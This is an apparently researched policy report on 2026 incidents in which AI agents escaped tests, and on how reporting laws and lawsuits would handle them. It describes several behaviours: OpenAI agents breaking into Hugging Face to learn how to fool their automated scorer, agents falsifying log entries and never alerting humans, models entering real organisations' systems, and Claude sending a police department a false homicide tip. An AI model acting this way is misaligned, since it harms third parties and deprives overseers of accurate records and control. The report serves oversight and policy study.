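Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, outsiders were demanding more detail. OpenAI promised a full technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study.

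On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

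The investigators also corrected OpenAI's (2026) first public statement, which had said that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions. The agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of finding one another, but they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. For five weeks, anyone who relied on OpenAI's first account would have thought that the remedy was to guard the answers better. Early incident reports are often wrong in this way, which is a reason to require a fuller report later.

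Some agents recognised that the attack was unauthorised, and a few refused to join it. But Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that investigators found only three to six agents that briefly considered telling a human about hacking or cheating, and none did.

The two reports also seem to disagree about whether the records are reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The statements may refer to different records, but the question matters because monitors and investigators both depend on such logs. Every falsification Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious experiment, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

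The investigators had limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI, and almost all their data came from July 7 or later. The scope they had agreed with the company did not cover the May messages, the events of July 19 or the quality of OpenAI's response. They could not question the research model that led the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it removed some context about how it had trained that model. The investigators took no payment, and they said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted.

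The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. Still, OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, but after the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and provided more data each time.

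Their report is good evidence of what the agents did during the attack. It does not cover why staff missed the earlier signs, which is the more important question for early warning. The only public account of that comes from OpenAI and the advisers it hired. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI's report left out the instructions it had given the agents.

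### How long the other cases took to come to light

The Hugging Face breach became public unusually fast. Other incidents took weeks or months to reach anyone outside the companies involved.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | The victim announced the attack on July 16 |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | The Australian agency received an email on September 10 |
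| German wiki (OpenAI) | From mid-May | Weeks before September | Outside researchers published on September 4 |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | July 24 | Anthropic began telling the victims on July 27 and the public on July 30 |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July | Google confirmed it on September 18, after a press report |

The Australian case began when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of test and training runs. The company waited another 29 days to email Services Australia, which runs Medicare.

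That email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The government was slow too, but its delay accounts for only nine of the 92 days. The agent's task was unrelated to hacking, so the problem was not limited to tests that told agents to attack something.

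SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The earliest posts date from mid-May, so a sign that OpenAI's agents were acting outside their limits was on the open internet about two months before the Hugging Face breach.

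OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company said it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". That is a poor reason, because repeated near misses show how common a danger is. OpenAI's August report had attributed the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Readers could have judged that description better if they had known about the wiki and the Medicare portal, which OpenAI's security team had recorded two weeks earlier.

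Anthropic moved faster. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside testing company's setup had left the connection open. Claude mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise, although one older model continued after recognising that its target was real.

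Anthropic told the public about the incidents six days after finding them. But records of the oldest had been in its files since April, and the company acknowledged that reading the logs as the tests ran would have helped it find the problem sooner. The two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

Google's case involved the same testing company, Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May and stopped once it recognised that they were real. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. Google contacted the victims but did not publicly confirm the incidents until September 18, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them.

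Publicity seems to have affected how quickly companies disclosed incidents. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, when the victim had already announced the attack. In the Medicare case, where the victim did not know, OpenAI took at least 29 days even to tell the victim. Severity could also explain the difference, because the Hugging Face attack was by far the largest of these incidents. But Anthropic disclosed smaller incidents in under a week, although nobody outside the company had noticed them, so a long delay was avoidable.

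### How one disclosure led to others

Within about ten days, OpenAI's statement of July 21 led to the discovery of break-ins at other companies that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. OpenAI's internal alerts in May and June had not had that effect. Anthropic says it began its review in response to the statement. The review uncovered Irregular's faulty setup. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular says it told the other developers at about that time. Google apparently learned of its May incidents this way.

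This is the clearest success for early warning in the 2026 record, and incident reporting in aviation works the same way. It also makes the earlier silence look more harmful. If OpenAI had told other developers in late May that its agents were reaching the internet during training, those developers might have checked their own tests before July. But they might also have ignored the warning, because a few strange messages are easier to dismiss than a break-in at a well-known company.

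A search also tends to find only the kind of failure it was designed to find. By September, Anthropic had scanned 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case of a model reaching the open internet, again in a test built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Finding only one more case in such a large collection was reassuring, but in October Anthropic disclosed a different group of incidents.

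In these incidents, Claude had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms it should not have and bypassed restrictions on access to public data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local governments. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone near the scene. Anthropic considered these incidents less severe than the earlier break-ins. But a false tip to the police could harm an innocent person, and a search for agents escaping their test environments might not find such a tip.

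### What companies and governments changed

Some responses have an obvious cause. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model by July 25 because that model had led the attack. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's August changes, which include a system that detects an attempt to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that after the October findings, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal tests.

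The day after the researchers published their findings about the wiki, OpenAI said it would release, within weeks, a framework for reporting such behaviour. It admitted that its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to CTech. OpenAI had by then spent weeks deciding not to disclose the episode, so the researchers' report probably prompted the change.

The causes of OpenAI's training delays are less clear. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned such run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI attributed its stricter safeguards to the Hugging Face incident "and, separately," to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, so some delay might have happened without the attack. Still, the pause held up OpenAI's own training, which makes it better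 evidence of a real response than a statement of concern would be.

In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The direct cause was therefore a preventive check made before release. The July attack may have made OpenAI apply its standards more strictly, but there is no public evidence of what it would have done without the attack. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

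Similar caution applies to reading "Pacing the Frontier" as a response to the Hugging Face attack. In this July open letter, AI company employees asked the US government for help in pacing AI development, which they warned could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Platformer later put the number of signatories at nearly 1,400. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Shane Legg. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but the concern it raised is older and broader than the attack, and a letter with so many signatures was probably in preparation before July 21.

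The attack gave signatories a concrete example. Ethan Perez, who leads the alignment team at Anthropic, said the right response was to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to Anthropic. But the letter did not commit any company to slow down alone, so it did not solve the problem of rivals that carry on. Some investors dismissed talk of a slowdown as an attempt by the leading companies to shape regulation in their favour.

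Governments also opened inquiries in several places, and Australia planned legislation. According to IANS, Anthropic's October disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. Anthropic had briefed the White House on the cases, so the government was responding to information a company had volunteered. The directive addresses the break-ins but is much narrower than the pacing tools the letter's signatories had requested.

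Some of the caution after July had causes other than the incidents. When Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed training its next model, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Companies were also reacting to rapid improvement in their models, which would have worried them even if no agent had broken into anything.

### How well early warning worked

The events of 2026 support the expectation that AI systems will fail visibly before they cause an irreversible catastrophe, at least for agents that cheat on their tasks. The agents attacked real targets, left detailed records and did limited damage. Developers studied the records and changed their procedures, and OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". There were also earlier signs. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue begun for a report on February and March 2026, lists 44 cases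 of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and engaged in some form of deception.

The same events are much less encouraging about *n* and *a*. OpenAI stopped the tests for good 68 days after the first message between agents, having let them continue after one alert and resumed them after another. It took this long even though stopping a test is far easier than recalling a released product or persuading a rival to wait. Victims did not reliably provide warning either. Hugging Face detected its attacker, but the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not detected theirs, and Services Australia began to investigate only after OpenAI's email.

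This comparison is somewhat unfair, because people now know which signs mattered. OpenAI's test launched tens of thousands of agents, and a message asking for a missing file does not look like the start of an attack. OpenAI's handling of the administrator-level break-in that responders found on July 5 is harder to excuse. By then OpenAI knew that its agents could take control of one of its systems, but it restarted the tests two days later without understanding how the agents were cooperating.

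The agents were only aiming for a better score on a test, so these delays did not lead to disaster. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. The signals of late May and June 27 existed because the agents did not conceal them. Cotra expects that later agents may hide from people, which would give fewer signals to a company that already needed several.

The known cases are also only the ones that somebody found. Most came to light because a company searched old records after July 21, and the wiki case came to light because outsiders rebuilt deleted pages. Platformer points out that nothing obliged OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did. A company that chose not to search, or not to publish, would have appeared to have a better safety record than Anthropic.

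## What reporting laws and lawsuits would catch

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, laws in California and the European Union already required AI developers to report serious incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. These laws can raise *n*, the chance that someone notices and reports a warning in time, only for events they define as incidents. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), none of the AI break-ins of 2026 clearly fits the states' definition.

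### Four laws and their triggers

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). New York's RAISE Act copies SB 53's definition of an incident almost word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 closely follows both laws. In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

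| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Much the same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after learning of it | "Without undue delay" |
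| Deadline if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |

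A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, makes the European deadline more precise. It gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The state fines are small, at less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for a $1 million fine, because California and New York can fine only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. In Europe, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would risk a fine of up to about $600 million. A start-up that trained a model above the computing threshold would also have to report an incident, but neither California's law nor New York's sets a fine for a start-up that fails to.

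The definitions matter more than the fines. The state rows below follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The EU Act rows follow the definition DLA Piper (2025) quotes.

| Law | Event | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights | Yes, a death or bodily injury |
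| California and New York | A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
| California and New York | The developer loses control of a model | Yes, a death or bodily injury |
| California and New York | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No, but it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour |
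| EU AI Act | An AI system causes death or serious harm to health | Yes |
| EU AI Act | It seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | Yes |
| EU AI Act | It infringes EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | An infringement is enough |
| EU AI Act | It causes serious harm to property or the environment | Yes |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | The breach is enough |

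California's rule on stolen model weights shows the problem most clearly. Nobody can recall a copied model, so the theft itself is irreversible. Yet a developer need not report the theft until it has led to a death or injury, and by then the thieves may have had the model for months. The EU Act likewise requires a report about critical infrastructure only once the disruption is irreversible.

The 24-hour rule mostly doesn't trigger any earlier. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but three of the four kinds of critical safety incident only count once harm has occurred. If thieves were about to use stolen weights in a first attack, the rule would not literally apply, because the theft would not yet have caused harm.

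### What developers must do before an incident

SB 53 is less reactive than its definition of an incident suggests, because it also imposes duties that apply before anyone is injured. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. A company may not punish an employee who works on these risks for warning the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public safety.

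New York will require large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the registration website opened on November 10. Registration is preventive in form, but developers have to provide names, addresses and owners, not evidence that a model is safe. Illinois goes further by requiring independent safety audits, which will be annual from 2028 according to Carahsoft, a supplier of government technology. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require them.

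A California developer that breaks its own framework faces the same fine as one that hides an incident. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reported that OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high". The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it was confident it had obeyed the law.

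This kind of rule let outsiders accuse a company of breaking the law before anyone was hurt, because the company had published what it promised to do. But the company wrote those promises itself, and it can make them vaguer or less demanding if it publishes a justification within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, so the Midas Project could not ask a court to decide.

The laws do little to pass warnings from one developer to another. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Officials may share reports with other parts of government, and they must publish anonymized summaries once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Unlike NASA's aviation reporting system, California's system has no public database of individual reports and no procedure for alerting rival companies quickly. If OpenAI had reported the July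 attack confidentially to California and published nothing, Anthropic might not have started the search that uncovered its own break-ins.

Confidentiality makes honest reporting less risky for a company that fears lawsuits. The Commission has also made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But neither gives the company immunity if someone sues over the same event.

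### A stress test of reporting criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested how well a set of reporting criteria would sort real incidents. They drew on rules from health, finance, aviation and other fields to write eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing laws exclude it, as many exclude military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the assessor escalates the case at once, whether or not anyone has been harmed.
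4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that the assessor should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

Each case ends in one of three ways. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

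| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Security researchers reached an exposed database of a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
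| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to tell police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-written news | Escalate |
| A network of websites planted Russian propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

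The criteria worked best for a distinct event with a clear cause, such as the espionage campaign. The discarded cases show a risk in the first criterion. Investigators may need months to establish whether AI helped with a ricin plot, so requiring proof of AI's role at the start could delay a report about the kind of weapon that is urgent under the third criterion.

The test is weaker evidence than its name implies. Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria, chose the ten incidents and judged the results themselves, and they say that other assessors might decide some cases differently. Their judgment mattered in the two cases of psychological harm and sexualised images, neither of which reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both passed the severity criterion once the assessors grouped many small harms together. The test also applied the assessors' own criteria and did not examine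 whether a prosecutor could have enforced SB 53 or the AI Act in each case.

Their reading of the laws is more useful here. They found four faults:

- Most triggers wait for confirmed harm, even when the developer can see the danger but not its consequences. A company may know that thieves took its weights and never learn what they did with them.
- The laws assess incidents one at a time. At its peak Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and each one on its own would have rated as a modest harm.
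- Some thresholds are impossible to check in practice. A developer cannot easily tell from its logs whether it has infringed an obligation that protects fundamental rights.
- The laws look for events with a beginning and an end, so they miss continuous harms. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

For continuous harms, they recommend the approach banks take to fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises the alarm when losses exceed a set level. An AI developer could similarly report a sudden rise in the number of users in distress. That would need shared definitions and regular measurements, which developers do not yet have.

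The first two faults matter most for irreversible catastrophe. EU financial rules already require banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause. The messages between OpenAI's agents, the posts on the German wiki and the break-in at the Medicare portal each looked minor when judged separately, but a similar rule for AI might have led OpenAI to treat them as signs of one problem.

Gomez and colleagues write that theft of weights counts under SB 53 if it leads to death, bodily injury or property damage, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower protections. The clause that requires companies to report theft covers only death or bodily injury, so the law is even more reactive than they say. If thieves used a stolen model to empty bank accounts, the developer would not have to report the theft under that clause.

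They also criticise the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion for missing moderate harm. Those thresholds apply to only one of the four triggers, and a single injury is enough for two of the others. Their example, a data breach that causes psychological harm to some of its 10,000 victims, would still not meet any of the triggers, because psychological distress is probably not "bodily injury".

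### The Hugging Face attack under state law

California officials said the attack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. They were clearly right about three of the four triggers. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion, even counting intangible property such as source code, as SB 53 does.

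The trigger for deception is harder to dismiss. The agents tried to fool OpenAI's automated scorer, and some falsified records of their own actions. Someone could argue that OpenAI had a duty to report this because the scorer and the records were part of its monitoring. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI had designed this one to elicit hacking. OpenAI could answer that a scorer measures performance and doesn't control anything, that the false entries were small experiments, and that cheating on a test does not show a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

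The outcome depends on that last phrase, and the developer is the first to interpret it. Cotra thought the agents' behaviour was more than halfway to an AI takeover, so by her account the risk had clearly increased. A company that would rather not report can reasonably take a less alarmed view. The only state trigger that works before harm therefore depends on the judgment of the developer, which has the strongest reason to find that nothing serious has happened.

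Even with a better definition, the law would have needed a short deadline to require a report before the agents entered Hugging Face on July 11. On June 27, OpenAI's responders found agents exchanging messages, and on July 5 they found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal system. The table shows when a report would have been due if the law had covered those discoveries.

| Deadline | Report due after June 27 discovery | Report due after July 5 discovery |
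|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | July 12 | July 20 |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | June 30 | July 8 |
| EU code for cybersecurity breaches, five days | July 2 | July 10 |

Under California's deadline, OpenAI could have obeyed the law and still reported after the attack began. Under the shorter deadlines, an official would have received a report before the attack, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services power only to review the report and pass it on, not to halt a test. The European Commission has stronger powers and can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it would have needed to understand the danger within about a day of a report on July 10.

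Unlike the EU Act, SB 53 clearly covers models that a company never releases. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes development, storage and internal use, and the reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Fixing the law's triggers would therefore be enough to extend the reporting duty to a research model like the one that led the attack.

### The dispute over European law

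OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but lawyers and commentators disagree about whether it had to. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is more doubtful that OpenAI had to report it. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the attack, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. They link to Bastians and Herbosch's article for this view, although its summary says the attack was reportable.

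Whether the attack counts as a serious incident depends largely on what "serious harm to property" means. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private source code. The attack may qualify if the phrase covers stolen code and the expense of securing the servers again, but probably not if it covers only physical or lasting damage. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but as Fischer and Presta point out, the guidelines are not binding. By signing the code of practice, OpenAI had at least promised to report such breaches.

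A second disagreement is over whether the duty to report covers models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The case for a duty to report is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, because it was already on sale, although OpenAI was testing it with some safeguards turned off. The other, a research model that most of the agents ran on, was never meant for release.

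*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. The Act's preamble gives this some support, because it excludes a provider's own model only if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to write the code of its commercial products might not qualify for this exclusion. A model that a company only studies would probably qualify, however dangerous it was. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts are questioning how far the EU's powers extend when models escape from tests.

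This uncertainty weakens the European law when early warning would help most. A developer usually has its most capable model for some time before releasing it, and if the duty to report starts only at release, the regulator may hear nothing until then.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. By late November the Commission was also questioning Anthropic (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This follow-up is an advantage over California, where the officials' decision about the threshold left OpenAI with no report to file. But the Commission could not issue fines until August 2, three weeks after the attack. GovAI notes that the European rules do not require an independent investigation, so the regulator still depends heavily on what the company tells it.

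### Proposals to report danger before harm

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, list some narrower duties. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about safety. An agent that escaped a test and explored other systems without taking personal data might trigger none of these rules.

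In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, though no new law required it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for incidents. A company that wants good relations with the government has a reason to follow them. Without a statute, it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not disclose an incident.

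A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", and it addresses the main fault in the state laws. Depending on its final wording, it could have covered the agents that reached the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack. Senators are also considering a duty of care, which would require companies to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. One version would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence of those steps.

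Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach about a month after OpenAI discovered it. In November 2026, the government accepted recommendations for earlier reporting of dangerous AI behaviour. OpenAI has since apologised to Australia and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A short reporting deadline removes this reason for waiting if the law lets companies correct their first report later, as California and New York do.

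Early triggers would produce many more reports, most of them about events that lead to no harm. AI agents often try to get around restrictions during tests, and an official who received a report of every case within 72 hours could easily miss an important one. Regulators could require immediate reports of a few grave events, such as stolen weights or an agent taking control of company systems, and regular summaries of the rest. NASA's experience with aviation reports suggests that volume alone is not a good reason to wait for injuries before requiring reports, but governments would have to hire people who can recognise what matters in AI reports.

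If Congress passes a reporting law, the states may accept it in place of their own. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let officials designate a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent, and a developer can then comply by following that rule. New York would still require copies of the reports.

### Lawsuits so far

Liability comes even later than reporting. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. The company says it has built strong protections for younger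 users and wants to work with the states.

The eight states' suits were less than two months old in early December, so any judgment is probably a long way off. They concern what ChatGPT told its users, not agents that break into computers, but they still test whether lawsuits can change an AI company's behaviour before a court rules.

Earlier cases suggest that lawsuits can lead AI companies to change their products before a trial. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company announced parental controls a week later and released them by the end of September. In October 2024 a mother sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company announced new protections for minors the same day. A year later it barred users under 18 from open-ended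 conversations, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle her case before any trial.

The timing suggests that the lawsuits prompted the changes, but the companies were under other pressure too. Newspapers covered both deaths widely, regulators were asking questions, and legislators were drafting rules for chatbots. OpenAI probably started work on parental controls before the suit, since it could hardly have designed them from nothing in a week. The companies also made these changes after the deaths, in response to a harm that could happen again, whereas deterring an irreversible catastrophe requires companies to act before the first one.

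Anyone suing over the Hugging Face attack would face greater obstacles. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta point out that this is hard to show when AI agents act by themselves, and conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility for such break-ins. A negligence claim does not require intent, but US courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which Hugging Face's probably were. A victim could try to show damage to its property, or rely on a contract if it had one with the developer. Even then, ordinary damages would be modest, making it hard to win the very large punitive award that Weil recommends for near misses.

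The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence from AI companies and to prove that an AI system had caused harm. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after the summer's incidents. A revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, makes producers strictly liable for defective software. Individuals can claim for death, injury, lost data and damaged property, except property they use only for work. Companies cannot claim, so the directive would not help another European company if an AI agent broke into its servers.

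## How much time the reactive tools buy

A lawsuit against an AI company can take years, and a new law usually takes at least a year, while AI models improve from month to month. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks. Liability, incident reporting and post-market monitoring can supply some of that time, but mostly in only one of three possible ways.

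### Three ways to gain time

Developers can slow down, so that dangerous models arrive later. People can learn of a danger sooner. Or they can respond faster once they know about it. People act before an irreversible catastrophe if

time to notice + time to report + time to respond < time from the first sign to the point of no return.

Slower AI development gives reactive tools more time to work, while earlier warning and faster response reduce the time they need. A day gained in any of these ways is equally valuable, provided someone uses it.

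Reporting and monitoring mainly help people learn of a danger sooner. Liability may slow a developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes, but this effect is weak when the damages would exceed the developer's assets. None of the three tools gives anyone the power to stop a dangerous project, so they do little to speed up the response.

### A timetable in days

The events of 2026 give a rough measure of the left side. The alert that ended OpenAI's tests came 68 days after its agents exchanged their first message. California then allows up to 15 days for a report. If no authority has the power to halt the activity, legislators have to create that power. California's SB 53 was quick by the standards of AI law, but it took about a year to come into force after its introduction in January 2025. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine the makers of general-purpose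 models until August 2026.

The middle column below shows a hypothetical case in which OpenAI understood the June 27 alert and New York's 72-hour deadline applied. The last column adds an official who already had the power to halt the tests.

| Step | Actual pace | Better noticing and reporting | The same, with a power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger | 68 days | 46 days | 46 days |
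| Reporting it | 15 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Passing a law like SB 53 | About 360 days | About 360 days | None needed |
| Total | About 443 days | About 409 days | 49 days |

Better detection and reporting save 34 days, or 8% of the total, while the power to halt saves about 360 days. A company that wants to stop doesn't need a law, and OpenAI began stopping its tests within hours of the July alert. The legal power to halt matters when a company refuses to stop, or when its rivals would continue without it.

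Even the fastest of these schedules might have been too slow in July. Hugging Face was breached 14 days after the June 27 alert, so a report within 72 hours would have left an official only 11 days to understand it and act.

### How fast AI is improving

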